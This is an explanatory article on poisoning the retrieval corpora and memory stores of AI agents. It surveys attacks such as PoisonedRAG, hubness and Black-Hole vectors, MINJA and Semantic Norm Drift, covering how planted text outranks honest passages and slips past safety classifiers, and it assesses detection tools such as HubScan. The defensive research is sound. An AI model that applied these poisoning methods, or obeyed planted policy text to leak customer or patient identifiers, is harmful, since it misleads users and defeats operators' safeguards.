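# Retrieval-Layer Defences Against Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents

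## What is context poisoning, and how does text reach an agent's context?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as a search engine or an email client, and acts on the results. The model contains only what it learned in training. Anything else it needs, such as a company's refund rules or a user's home address, has to be in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The usual way to put it there is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a query arrives, the system fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus or knowledge base, and the model answers from them. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of records from earlier sessions, and often search it in much the same way.

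Context poisoning means planting text in a corpus or a memory so that it misleads the agent that retrieves it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or the user's conversation. Both the corpus and the memory take in new text all the time, some of it from unvetted people and programs.

### One question, five passages

Suppose an electronics shop runs a support agent, and a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop. The shop's system has already cut its documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model. The output is an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The system now does the same to the customer's question and compares the result with the stored embeddings. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

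sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the embedding of the shop's returns policy is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing, and the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The table adds four more passages, with invented scores.

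| Stored passage | Written by | Similarity | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy: laptops, 30 days | Staff | 0.96 | Yes |
| Forum post: laptops, 90 days (false) | A member of the public | 0.94 | Yes |
| Returns policy: phones | Staff | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warranty repairs for laptops | Staff | 0.64 | No |
| Office holiday calendar | Staff | 0.00 | No |

Top-k retrieval returns the k stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's embedding. With k = 3, the first three rows make up the retrieved context, which goes into the prompt with the customer's question. Two of them cover laptop returns and contradict each other. The warranty page, which might have been useful, was left out because the forum post ranked above it.

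This process did not use the second column. As Bhowmik (2026) observes of agent memory in *The Price of Safety*, similarity ranking "never checks trust", and a convincing false entry can rank as high as a true one. The ranking may also have no minimum score. The agent in Bhowmik's experiments has none and fetches the ten most similar memories for each question, so a thin store yields ten results whether or not ten are relevant. At k = 5, the shop's model would also get the holiday calendar.

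Some systems search by keyword, by links in a graph of facts, or by a mixture of methods. These methods change what counts as a match, but they do not by themselves take into account who wrote the text. *Memory and context poisoning*, a training page from the security company Snyk, notes that retrieval looks for relevant information, which is not the same as verified information.

### Two stores, and who can write to them

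More people and tools usually add text to a corpus than its owner realizes. In the shop, staff write the policy pages, and customers post in the forum and open support tickets. A web crawler copies product pages from manufacturers' sites, and other tools add reports and call transcripts. Several of these sources only pass on text that someone else wrote, so anyone who controls a page the crawler visits can, in effect, write to the corpus.

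It is harder to see how an attacker's text gets into memory, because nominally only the agent writes to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which later sessions can use. Long-term memory holds facts (a user's preferences, a policy), experiences (what the agent tried and how it went) and procedures (steps to reuse on similar tasks). The paper models a memory system as three parts: a store S, a write function W that turns the agent's current context into an update to S, and a retrieval function R that maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. The attacker in this model has no direct access to S and can change it only by getting text into the context that W processes.

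Dash and colleagues find four channels through which W operates:

- An explicit instruction in the input tells the agent to store something, and it stores exactly that.
- The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, contains a general rule to keep whatever looks relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- The agent condenses its history into a summary and stores that, either because the session is ending or because the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) is full.
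- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Only the first is a direct write. The other three depend on what the model infers from text that may include a web page or an email that arrived ten minutes earlier. The attacker in this study is therefore weak, an outsider who can only put text where the agent will come across it in ordinary work. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on.

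Other studies assume that the attacker has more access, or a different kind. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) sort published attacks by what the attacker must control. Some attacks require control of the corpus itself, some require only the ability to send the agent ordinary queries, and others require control of a single web page that the agent visits. They conclude that the write surface includes anything the agent observes that can affect what it stores. An inventory of database permissions would miss most of the write surface.

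The problem is wider if the shop keeps one memory for all its customers, because one customer's claim can then surface in another's session. The second customer has no way of knowing that the first exists. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory stores from their threat model, so their results don't cover this case, though it is an obvious concern for a business.

### How poisoning differs from an injected instruction

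Prompt injection is the older and better-known attack. Someone places an instruction in text that the model will process, and the model follows it instead of the operator or the user. In its classic form, the effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, so the attacker has to start again when the session closes. Poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, needs only one successful write, because the text stays in the store and the agent can retrieve it in later sessions.

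Poisoned text can therefore take effect long after an agent stores it. An agent may summarise a web page on Monday and act on the summary three weeks later, in a different session and on a different task. Lin and colleagues note that a detector which examines one turn at a time cannot connect the two events. They also argue that larger context windows will not remove the need for memory stores, and so will not remove this problem. A larger window helps recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to the next.

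Poisoned text also need not contain an instruction. The forum post in the example simply states a wrong number. Detectors built for prompt injection look for signs of a command and do much worse when those signs are missing. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84.44% of planted texts with recognisable markers but 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

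Prompt injection and poisoning overlap. An injected instruction can put content into memory, as in the first of the four write channels, and a document in a corpus can carry an instruction that takes effect each time a query retrieves it. Both count as poisoning because the content stays in a store. For such an attack to work, something must be written to the store, the written content must be what the attacker wanted, and a later query must retrieve it.

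Memory and Context Poisoning is the sixth entry, ASI06, in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a peer-reviewed framework to which more than 100 experts contributed. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives a short definition of the entry in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck from January 2026. Adversaries poison RAG stores, memory or context windows to "plant false knowledge, bias logic ..." across sessions or agents (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The slide still uses the release-candidate title, "Memory & Context Injection", but a vendor handbook, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, uses the same wording under the final title.

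OWASP's definition is broader because it counts the context window itself as a target, so it includes text that never enters a store. The launch announcement in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) still emphasises persistence, summarising ASI06 as poisoning that changed behaviour long after the first interaction.

### Why stored text gets more credit than user input

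Agents often treat a passage of unknown origin with less suspicion than a request from a logged-in user, partly because the model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no structural line between instructions and data. Dash and colleagues add that when text from several origins shares a context, the model cannot reliably work out which piece came from where. If the system did not record the source of a passage when it stored the text, the model cannot reconstruct it later.

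Summaries make the problem worse. Snyk illustrates this with a fictional travel company, whose booking assistant hears a customer repeat a false price and stores it as a general pattern, without the doubt or the name of the person who made the claim. Snyk calls the result "trust inversion": designers assume memory is distilled and therefore clean, so the agent scrutinises it less than a fresh message. An invented example is weak evidence, but Lin and colleagues report some experimental support from Mao and colleagues. In that work, a user made a claim in one session, and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited the notes.

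The authority that text carries also depends on where in the prompt it ends up. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by the co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a case from Cisco's research. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copied a software repository and approved installing the packages it depended on. An attacker's text could reach the agent's persistent memory this way, and through it the system prompt, which carries more authority than anything a user types. The effect lasted across sessions, projects and reboots. Anthropic closed this path in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The fix gives stored text less authority but does not check whether a memory is true.

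Lin and colleagues cite an attack in which a sufficiently salient memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called. This shows that retrieved text can override the user, but not how often it does. It is safer to say that many systems don't mark stored text as less trusted, and so have no basis for discounting it.

### Where a defence can act

Bhowmik names three points at which a defence can act. A write-time defence screens content before the system stores it. A read-time defence filters retrieved content before it enters the context. An act-time defence checks a memory just before the agent uses it, which in a system that only answers questions is when the model answers. The survey by Lin and colleagues divides the same process into more phases and adds two later ones, the spread of an entry between agents and its eventual removal.

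A write-time check has more information about a record's origin. In Bhowmik's set-up, it receives the whole conversational turn and the speaker's identity, and it judges each turn once. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of defences for persistent memory, points out that the check must judge a candidate record from its content, the channel it came through and the state of the memory at that moment, without information about which records a later query will retrieve together. Several entries may each look harmless but mislead in combination.

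At read time the system can see that combination, because it has the query and the passages retrieved for it, and it can count how many share a source. The drawback is that it must judge the same entry again every time a query retrieves it. One run of Bhowmik's experiment had 750 conversational turns to screen at write time, but its 255 questions, at ten memories each, produced 2,550 judgements at read time. Those judgements were also poorly informed, since his filter saw neither the question nor the turn each memory came from, though a designer could supply both.

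Retrieval-layer defences work at these first two points, storage and retrieval. They include rules about which texts may enter which collection, records of where each text came from, and monitoring of what the retriever returns. Checks on the model's answer or the agent's actions belong to a different layer, but are also worth having.

Some memory enters an agent's context without being retrieved. Dash and colleagues tested two agents that handle memory differently. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool, whereas HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a monitor on the retriever can't check it. Once a planted entry was in memory, it influenced a later session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. The researchers attribute this gap largely to the automatic loading. An agent built like HERMES therefore has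 to rely mainly on controlling what gets stored.

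## How can a few poisoned entries dominate what an agent retrieves?

A corpus may hold millions of texts, but the retriever passes only k of them to the model. An attacker who wants to mislead the model about one question has to outrank only the legitimate texts closest to that question, which may be very few. With k = 5, three planted passages are a majority of the passages the model receives.

A few poisoned entries can dominate retrieval in three ways. Several planted texts can fill the results of a single query, one planted text can decide the answer even when the other results are legitimate, or one entry can become a hub that appears in the results of many unrelated queries. A monitor that counts sources within a query could detect the crowding, and one that counts appearances across queries could detect the hub. Both would have little evidence of an attack when only one passage out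 of five is poisoned but it decides the answer.

### Retrieved, then believed

Most work on this problem starts from the analysis that Zou, Geng and colleagues published as *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the model. In the harder of the two settings they tested, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. They measure success over M target questions:

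ASR = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the clean corpus and Γ is the set of planted texts. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts retrieved for question Qᵢ, and Rᵢ is the false answer. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A planted text can affect the result only if it is retrieved into E, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. It must then lead the model to answer Rᵢ, which is the generation condition.

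The comparison attacks show what happens when one condition fails. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, texts that only echoed the question took all five places in the results, but the model gave the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts optimised to force a particular output, without regard to the question's subject, never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false passages that had not been tuned for the retriever took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one text, these untuned passages took 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

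Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were malicious. The attack succeeded more often as that number rose, and its success rate was very high when more than three were malicious. With fewer, the model could still find the right answer in the clean passages for some questions.

### Why a large corpus gives little protection

In the main experiments, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question and set k = 5. The table shows their results with Google's PaLM 2 as the model and an attacker who had no access to the retriever.

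| Collection | Clean texts | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 21,015,324 | 95% | 95% |

The Wikipedia row uses the target questions from Natural Questions. Questions from the other two datasets gave success rates of 100% and 94% against the same collection. The five planted texts make up about one in 536,000 texts in the smallest collection and one in 4.2 million in the largest, but the success rate does not decline steadily as collections get larger.

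Top-k retrieval returns the k texts that score highest for a query, so a planted text gets in if fewer than k others score higher. If a fraction p of the n clean texts score higher, the planted text has n × p rivals. Adding documents on other subjects raises n but lowers p, so the number of rivals stays the same. The electronics shop could add a million phone manuals to its corpus and the false forum post about laptop returns would still come second. Only additional clean documents about laptop returns could push it out of the top k, and a shop may have only one document on that subject.

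Retrieving more passages helps somewhat. At k = 50, five planted texts are about a tenth of what the model reads, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, and the longer prompt takes more computation to process. Rewording each question before the search reduced the attack's success on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text had its own wording. Zou and colleagues also tried Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate designs that assess whether retrieved passages are relevant and useful. The attacker without retriever access still succeeded 73% to 87% of the time, which is unsurprising because the planted texts are relevant, though false.

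Attacks succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, at rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. One plausible reason is that the agent chooses its own search terms, which may differ from the question the attacker expected.

These experiments used only 100 target questions per dataset, all with short factual answers, and the system answered just 70% to 83% of them correctly even without an attack. The language models (PaLM 2, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and others) are also old, and newer ones may handle contradictory passages better. The retrieval findings are less likely to be outdated, because they depend on the embeddings and on how little legitimate text matches a given question.

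The planted texts also rarely turned up for other questions. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 such questions to the poisoned corpus, 0.3% retrieved a planted text, or 0.9% when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters. Counting how often each document appears across all queries would not make these texts stand out, although they fill nearly every place in the results for the one question they target.

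### One document among honest ones

Five planted texts are conspicuous to anyone who looks at the results for that question. Later work reduced the number to one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that is limited to one added text per query and still outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) also plant a single document, to target multi-hop questions, where the answer depends on relationships between several people, places or events. Across six language models, they report significantly higher success rates than earlier attacks and less detection by existing RAG defences.

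"Dominance" in that title means influence over the answer. The planted document takes up one place in the results, as any honest document might. To influence the answer, it has to be more convincing to the model than the passages around it and what the model learned in training. Raising k or capping the number of passages per source does little about this, because there is only one planted passage.

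It is unclear how far the result extends. *One Shot Dominance* notes in its limitations section that the attack mainly concerns factual knowledge and was tested mainly on public collections such as Wikipedia. Reasoning tasks, open-ended questions, and private collections with strict access controls or content checks remain largely untested. A company's policy archive is more like these private collections than like Wikipedia.

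### Hubs

Even without an attacker, some points in high-dimensional spaces lie unusually close to many others, so a retriever returns them for unrelated queries. These points are called hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can create a much stronger hub than those that occur naturally. Their main test used 25,000 text captions as queries against a gallery of 5,000 images, so an even split would rank each image first for five captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a single altered image ranked first for more than 21,000, or about 84% of all the queries.

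The attacker needed the embedding model's parameters and 100 sample queries to produce that hub. The hub then worked on thousands of captions not used to make it. Zhang and colleagues also describe hubs restricted to one topic, which appear for every query about cars, for example, but not for other queries. These hubs are harder to spot in overall statistics because they account for a much smaller share of all results.

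The figure of 21,000 shouldn't be applied to text corpora, because it comes from an image retrieved by captions. An image can be altered slightly without a viewer noticing, whereas text changes by at least a character or a word, which is easier to detect. An earlier text attack by Zhong and colleagues, which Zou's team ran for comparison, used passages of random characters intended to match any question. These passages met the retrieval condition, since the retriever returned them readily, but they mostly failed the generation condition, with the model giving the attacker's answer in only 1% to 3% of cases.

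It can still do harm by taking places from useful texts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied this on text collections, with what they call the Black-Hole Attack. It depends on a geometric property of embeddings. Suppose the embeddings scatter around an average point c, and let m be their total variance, meaning the variances in all dimensions added together. The expected squared distances are then:

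- from a stored embedding x to the centre: E|x − c|² = m
- from x to another, independent embedding y: E|x − y|² = 2m

The expected squared distance between a stored text and a query drawn from the same distribution is 2m, twice the expected squared distance m between the centre and the query, because the text and the query both deviate from the average. In a space with many dimensions, actual distances stay close to these expected values, so a typical stored text is about √(2m) from the query, while anything at the centre is about √m away, or 29% closer. Real collections have almost nothing near the centre, so few stored texts are as close to the query as an item placed there. In a space with few dimensions, distances vary more, and some stored text is usually closer to the query than the centre is. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a central point was almost never the nearest neighbour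 in 10 dimensions, but it was the nearest 100% of the time in 1,000.

This analysis gives another reason why corpus size offers little protection. The effect roughly requires the number of dimensions that carry real variance to exceed the logarithm of the number of stored vectors, and making the store a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to that logarithm. Real texts also fall into topics, which weakens the effect of any single overall centre as the store grows. Within a small group of similar texts, though, the effect held at every database size tested, up to 100,000. The group's centre was the nearest neighbour for more than 74% of vectors under cosine similarity.

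Li and colleagues measure the attack with Malicious Occupancy@10, the average share of a query's top ten results that are planted vectors. Planted vectors made up 1% of the store. With exact search, occupancy was 68% to 77% on HotpotQA, 47% to 58% on Natural Questions and 30% to 55% on MS-MARCO, depending on the embedding model. Faster approximate indexes gave similar figures. The headline result, that up to 94.4% of queries were "successfully attacked", comes from HotpotQA. It counts queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten, not queries answered wrongly. By the same count, the lowest result on MS-MARCO was 46%.

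An attacker needs little access to the database. When the attacker had the same embedding model as the database but no access to the stored vectors, poisoned entries filled more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 datasets, and 98.3% on the worst affected. The attack was much weaker on the other four, where the queries and documents had nearly the same distribution in the embedding space. On a collection of 138 million documents, poisoned entries filled 64% of the top-ten places when the attacker had full access to the vectors and 82% when the attacker had none.

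Li and colleagues also tested how this affects the answers of LongRAG, a question-answering system. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset. An attacker can make the system much less useful without writing a different false answer for each question.

Two conditions narrow the threat. First, the attacker can need many planted vectors. One per cent of MS-MARCO, which has about 9 million documents, is some 90,000 vectors, whereas *PoisonedRAG* uses five texts per question. Second, the attacker must be able to insert vectors directly, with whatever text attached. That could happen when an organisation downloads a dataset whose embeddings someone else has computed, but not when the shop itself embeds a forum user's post. Li and colleagues note that recomputing every embedding with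 a new model removes the planted vectors, though they consider it too expensive to do often.

### When the store is an agent's memory

The same two conditions apply to memory, but the store is usually much smaller, and its entries may be records of past actions that the agent imitates. AgentPoison, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, was the first of the well-known attacks on memory. As Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe it, the attack requires access to the embedding model and uses a trigger, a cue in the query that causes the agent to retrieve the planted records. Without the cue, the records are meant not to be retrieved. MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2025), requires only that the attacker can send the agent queries, like any other user. The agent then writes the harmful records into its own memory as it answers. Database permissions do not prevent this, so MINJA is the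 more worrying of the two for a service whose customers share one memory.

In a third attack, MemoryGraft, about 10 poisoned records in a memory of 110 (about 9%) led to harmful retrieval roughly 48% of the time, according to Ahad and colleagues.

A planted record can dominate retrieval more easily when it competes with few honest records on the same subject. An agent like HERMES loads its whole persistent memory at the start of every session, so a planted entry faces no competition and meets the retrieval condition for every query without having to resemble any of them.

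People already attempt this outside laboratories. According to Ahad and colleagues, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to poison the memory of AI assistants over 60 days.

### Semantic Norm Drift: one document and three agents

In their own experiment, Ahad and colleagues planted a document that reads like an ordinary company policy. They call the attack Semantic Norm Drift because it changes what the agents take the rules to be. In their pipeline, one agent retrieves governance policies, a second summarises what they require, and a third writes a report for executives. All three search one shared store, and the system writes their outputs back to it between sessions. The store started with 90 genuine documents, and each agent received the top three results (k = 3) for its query.

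The attacker can upload one document and do nothing else. They know the general field (finance or health records) but not the agents' exact queries, the language model or the embedding model. The document leads the agents to write reports containing an identifier that data-protection rules forbid there, such as a customer number or a patient's record number.

Ahad and colleagues prepared 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. They tested each one separately, comparing the pipeline's outputs with and without it. Their measure of the effect is a simple difference:

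CDG = ASR(with the document) − ASR(without it)

ASR here is the share of the three agents' outputs that contain the forbidden identifier. A CDG (causal drift gap) of 1 means the document turned all three from clean to violating. On the main model, gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the 70 documents had an effect, with a mean gap of 0.69 across those 65. A third of them affected all three agents. The other five documents had no measurable effect because the model already included the identifier unprompted. Four other models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, had mean gaps of 0.51 to 0.64.

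To reach all three agents, a document has to rank in the top three for three different queries, which in effect makes it a small hub. Ahad and colleagues later use this property to detect the document, with a method they call Retrieval Concentration Monitoring.

### What the safety classifiers caught

Four safety classifiers checked the text when the document entered the store, when each agent retrieved it, and when the agents' combined output was ready. The table shows the share of documents each classifier flagged.

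| Classifier | On entry | On retrieval | In the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 0% to 4.5% | 30% |
| AprielGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, none of the four classifiers detected anything, but this is true only of the last two. AprielGuard's miss is the most striking because its developers trained it specifically on memory poisoning. Fifty-four of the 70 documents passed every classifier at every stage, but all four classifiers flagged all ten comparison entries, which imitated AgentPoison and MINJA.

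Ahad and colleagues attribute the evasion to the policy style. To test this, they reduced five documents to blunt orders. WildGuard blocked four of the five, which fits their explanation. But AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each blocked only one, so the policy style can't be the main reason those two classifiers missed the originals, at least in this sample of five.

With 59 of the 65 effective documents, the main model cited the planted policy as its authority in its reasoning before it complied. This suggests that the model treated the policy as a company rule it was supposed to follow. The classifiers missed these citations because they checked only the finished report.

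### Twenty sessions

For the long-run test, Ahad and colleagues took 14 documents that had shown strong effects, ran each with four models, and measured the 56 combinations at the start and after 5, 10 and 20 simulated sessions. They tracked the share of outputs that stayed free of the identifier, relative to the start:

SDR(T) = (1 − ASR(T)) / (1 − ASR(0))

This ratio fell to 0.193 by session 5, and was 0.185 at session 10 and 0.193 at session 20. Four-fifths of the remaining safe behaviour disappeared within five sessions and did not return. In the comparison runs without a planted document, the ratio rose slightly, to about 1.14, so ordinary accumulation of outputs in the store doesn't explain the fall. Violations still increased in six of those clean runs, because two of the models tended to produce patient identifiers in health-record reports.

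The size of the effect depends heavily on how one counts violations. A strict text search found the forbidden identifier in 19.5% of cases, while a second language model, acting as judge, found it in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues say the gap arose because many outputs conveyed the identifier without using its exact name. That may be so, but the higher figure rests on one model's judgement, and a company worried about leaked customer numbers would want to know how many reports actually contained one.

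### Sixty-four failures and the wrong culprit

A compliance officer who finds patient numbers in the reports would want to know what went wrong. Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods for finding out, taken from *Who&When*, a 2025 study of how to trace failures in multi-agent systems. They used 64 cases in which they knew the planted document was the cause.

One method attributed all 64 cases to the model. Another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. The abstract reports only the first result, as though it were the result of the whole attribution system. None of the three methods did well. The best was 50% accurate, while *Who&When* reported 53.5% accuracy on ordinary failures. The methods were designed to find which agent caused a failure and when, so identifying a bad document in the store was outside their original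 task.

Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap. They warn that an organisation that blames the model will retrain it but leave the document in the store, so the violations will come back. They also offer a proof that no audit of the model can tell a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, arguing that the two can produce identical session logs.

The proof applies only to an auditor who works from the logs and sees nothing unusual in a document styled as a policy. An auditor who runs the same model on a clean store can tell a misaligned model from a misled one, because only the misaligned model will keep misbehaving. Ahad and colleagues' own diagnostic method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, similarly removes suspect entries and runs the pipeline again. The finding is better read as a reason to record what each agent retrieved and to examine the store before retraining anything.

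The test was also small. With only ninety documents and three retrieved per query, a planted policy had little competition from legitimate ones. *PoisonedRAG* worked against millions of texts, but its attacker knew the exact question, while here the attacker has to guess what the agents will ask. It is therefore unclear whether one policy-styled document would reach all three agents in a store with thousands of real policies. The models were small too, at 20 billion parameters or fewer, and gpt-oss-20b both generated many of the test documents and served as the main agent. Nearly all the results come from one software framework, LangGraph with a ChromaDB store. In a pilot on another framework, AutoGen, four of five documents worked without changes.

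## How can a monitor find a document that too many different queries retrieve?

The simplest way to find a hub is to run many queries and count how often the retriever returns each document. For a set of queries Q, the appearance count of a document d is

N(d) = Σ_{q in Q} 1[ d is among the top k results for q ]

Dividing the count by the number of queries gives the document's hub rate, the share of queries that retrieve it.

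Each query returns k documents whatever the collection contains, so the average number of appearances per document depends only on the number of queries, k, and the number of documents. With 10,000 queries and k = 5, there are 50,000 appearances, an average of 0.5 for each of 100,000 documents. If these were spread at random, about 61% of the documents would never appear, and only one or two would appear six times or more. A document with 400 appearances is in the results of 4% of all queries and has 800 times the average count. Natural hubs make real counts more uneven than random ones, but 400 would still stand out.

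Whether frequent retrieval of a document is suspicious depends on the queries. If 400 customers of the electronics shop ask how long they have to return a laptop, the returns policy should appear 400 times. A monitor that works from query logs therefore has to merge repeated questions, or check how many subjects the queries cover. "Dominance alert" is a convenient name for a warning sent when such a measure passes a set threshold. Published tools have their own names for the measures, such as hub rate and Wide Retrieval Coverage.

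### Cisco's scanner

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes HubScan, an open-source scanner from Cisco that examines a whole index at once. It works with four common systems for storing embeddings (FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate).

The scanner first assembles its queries. It groups the stored embeddings into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a query. It then adds the embeddings of randomly chosen documents and, if the operator has them, real user queries. In the experiments, each scan used 10,000 queries, half cluster centres and half random documents, with k = 20. Without real queries, the scan measures which documents lie close to other documents, and the stored documents may differ from what users ask about. Habler and colleagues list this dependence on representative queries as a limitation.

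Next, the scanner runs the queries and scores each document by how often it appears in the results. An appearance adds more to the score when the document ranks near the top or is very close to the query.

The scanner then has to decide which totals are abnormal. The textbook method is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but a strong hub inflates both. Habler and colleagues use the median instead, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. In its usual form, this robust z-score is

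z(d) = (h(d) − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where h(d) is the document's hub rate, and the constant makes the result comparable to ordinary standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose nine documents appear 36, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 44 and 4,000 times. The mean is 480 and the standard deviation about 1,245, so the ordinary z-score of the hub is only 2.8. The median is 40 and the MAD is 2, which gives the hub a robust z-score of more than 1,300. Habler and colleagues treat anything above 5 as a potential threat.

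A high count doesn't distinguish a popular page from a document that unrelated queries retrieve. For this, the scanner sorts the queries into C clusters by meaning and works out what share p of the document's appearances comes from each. It then computes a normalised entropy:

spread(d) = −Σ p log p / log C

The spread is 0 when all of a document's appearances come from one cluster and 1 when they come equally from every cluster. With four clusters, a document whose appearances were split equally between two would score 0.5. The returns policy would score low however many customers asked about returns. In the tests, the spread was 0.92 for hubs aimed at all queries and 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject, so this check helps only with general hubs.

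The scanner also adds random noise to the queries, repeats the search for the 200 highest-scoring documents, and divides each document's new appearance count by its old one. A ratio near 1 raises the document's score, because a hub should be central enough to survive small changes in the query. The evidence for this check is confusing. Habler and colleagues tested it with noise of 0.15 per dimension, while the default is 0.01. With 512 dimensions, noise of that size is more than three times as long as the query itself, so the test did not measure stability under small changes. The carefully optimised hubs changed their counts by less than 4%, while a cruder set changed by up to 68%. They credit the check with catching the cruder hubs, but an unstable document has a low ratio, which the scanner treats as less suspicious.

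The scanner also checks for groups of near-identical documents, in case an attacker spreads a hub over several copies. The final score is a weighted sum of the results, with weights of 1.0 for the robust z-score, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability, so it depends mostly on the appearance count. Documents in the top 1% of scores receive a HIGH verdict, so even a clean collection produces HIGH verdicts.

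### How many planted hubs it found

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items and measured how many the scanner found within an alert budget, the share of the collection that someone is willing to review. They generated the hubs with Zhang and colleagues' optimisation method, which did not take the scanner into account.

| Collection | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Recall (hubs found) | Precision (reviewed items that were hubs) |
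|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The paper also claims the scanner found every planted hub in the two image collections at a budget of 0.1%. That can't be right, because each collection held ten hubs and 0.1% of about 5,000 items is only five or six.

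When Habler and colleagues used only the appearance count on Food-101, it found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget. Adding the spread check raised this to 100%. The full scanner found 90%, so the remaining checks may have made it miss one hub, though with ten hubs a difference of one means little.

Many hubs at once are harder to find, because they shift the baseline against which the scanner measures each document. Habler and colleagues tested the robust z-score alone on five collections, varying the planted share from 0.1% to 30%. They measured the AUC, the probability that a planted item outranks a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 1.00 in every collection when planted items made up 2% or less. At 10%, it fell to 0.76 on a collection of computer code and 0.87 on medical abstracts, and at 30% to 0.62 and 0.69. In the Black-Hole Attack described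 by Li and colleagues, planted items make up 1% of the store, which is within the range where detection was perfect, but Habler and colleagues did not test the scanner against that attack.

### When the median is zero

All three collections were small. With 10,000 queries, k = 20 and about 5,000 items, each item appears 40 times on average, so the median and the MAD are meaningful. In a large collection, both may be zero.

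Habler and colleagues' scan of a million clean MS-MARCO passages, which they ran to see how ordinary text scores, fell in this range. They say they used the same configuration as before. If that includes the 10,000 queries, the scan could retrieve at most 200,000 different passages, so at least 800,000 never appeared. The median count would then be 0. Because most passages would have exactly that count, the MAD would also be 0, and the formula would divide by zero. Weighting appearances by rank wouldn't help, because passages that never appeared would still score 0.

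The paper doesn't explain what the scanner does in this case. If it gave every document a score of zero, it would miss all the hubs. If it divided by a tiny constant, a passage that appeared only once would look like an extreme outlier, but the scores in the audit were modest, which suggests that the scanner didn't do this.

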